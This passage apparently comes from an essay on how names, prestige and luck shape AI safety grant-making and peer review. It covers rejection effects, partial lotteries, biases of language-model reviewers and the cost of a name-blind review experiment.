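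Losers were also less likely to apply for the programme's mid-career grant (40% did, compared with 59% of winners). Among applicants, about 25% of losers and 44% of winners succeeded. If losers had applied as often as winners and still succeeded about 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won the grant. In fact, 10% of losers and 26% of winners did, so the difference in application rates accounts for roughly a third of the gap.

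The effect may be smaller at other funders. AI safety differs because its researchers can turn to companies or leave for well-paid work elsewhere, but a first grant or a place at MATS probably leads to later opportunities in the same way. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, so that good ones don't conclude applying again is pointless. A fund that already averages its managers' scores could include the average in the rejection letter.

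A funder could also admit that luck decides close cases. It would fund the clearly strong proposals, reject the clearly weak ones and hold a lottery for the rest. An applicant's name couldn't influence the draw, and losing it would give the next funder no reason to think badly of the applicant.

Some research funders use partial lotteries, though there seems to be little evidence on whether they select better or worse projects. No AI safety funder seems to have tried one. A lottery would also serve as an experiment, because the winners and losers would differ only by chance. MATS could draw lots for its last places among people on its waiting list, then track the careers of everyone in the draw. One year's list would reveal only large differences, but MATS could combine several years. Applicants who fail the first screen would not benefit, since they would never reach the draw.

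### How AI reviewers respond to prestige and polish

MATS used a language model for its first screen of applications in 2026, and other organisations will probably do the same as they receive more. A model is easier to test for bias than a person because it has no memory of earlier copies of a manuscript. *Prestige over merit* (2025) collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o-mini, most of them to a single manuscript with different combinations of 40 invented names, four institutions and ten academic fields. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same test. The institution was the main source of bias, and the model clearly penalised manuscripts from less prestigious institutions.

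GPT-4o-mini is small and now old, but *When AI reviews science* (2026) found a similar bias in two models. Telling them that a paper came from a prestigious source raised its score by 0.25 points on average, while telling them it came from an obscure one lowered it by 0.72. Among the finance reviewers, by contrast, Smith's name helped the paper more than Inoua's hurt it. AI reviewers may therefore be particularly hard on unknown authors, though the two experiments are too different to compare exactly.

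*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025) used a design closer to the situation of lay contributors. It put the names of leading economists on some copies of 330 economics papers, and made-up names with no academic or professional affiliation on others. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) reviews recent research on AI reviewers and reports that they can favour prominent authors and elite institutions.

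AI-written proposals also have an advantage when AI models review them. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), human reviewers gave proposals about 3.5 points on average, whether a human or an AI had written them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave AI-written proposals 4.47 and human ones 3.59, and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave them 4.41 and 3.47. The gap was widest for clarity and structure and narrowest for whether the methods suited the scientific goal, where human reviewers put the human author at or near the top. Neither model favoured proposals from its own company's AI.

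A newcomer who writes plainly and without AI, as LessWrong asks, could therefore lose almost a point if a programme screens applications with a model like these. The AI-written version would probably fail LessWrong's automatic check.

An organisation can test its own system for these biases. MATS could remove names and referees' employers from old applications, run them through the screen again and see which applicants move up. Even a test with thousands of applications would be cheap at the price AAAI-26 paid for its AI reviews.

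### From trained researchers to lay contributors

Nearly all of these experiments compare one trained researcher with another. Even Inoua, the unknown author in the finance experiment, had a university post and a Nobel laureate as a co-author. A lay contributor has less standing, so reviewers who rely on names might treat one more harshly.

Tomkins and colleagues summarise an experiment that provides some evidence against this. The economist Rebecca Blank randomly hid or showed the authors' names on 1,498 submissions to the *American Economic Review*. Authors from outside academia did better when reviewers could see who they were. Most of them were presumably professional economists, perhaps at banks or government agencies, so their employers' names may have worked as credentials that lay contributors don't have.

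The finding that applies best to AI safety is that a name can change how people judge identical work. Reviewers of alignment theory have even less to check a paper against than finance reviewers do, so names may well influence them at least as much. The size of the effect doesn't carry over, nor does any estimate of how many outsiders it harms. These experiments keep the work the same and change the name, but lay submissions usually differ from insiders' work in other ways. MadHatter's agenda, for example, would have claimed to explain all of religion and history even if it had been anonymous.

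AI safety researchers could measure the effect of names directly. Suppose an unknown author's name raises the rejection rate from 48% to 65%, as it did in finance. An experiment would need about 130 reviews with the name and 130 without it to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. Those reviews would cost about $130,000 at $500 each, the base rate that the Alignment Journal proposed for a 20-page paper. Few alignment topics have 260 qualified reviewers, so the organisers would have to spread the reviews over many papers. The papers would also have to be unpublished so that reviewers couldn't look up the authors.
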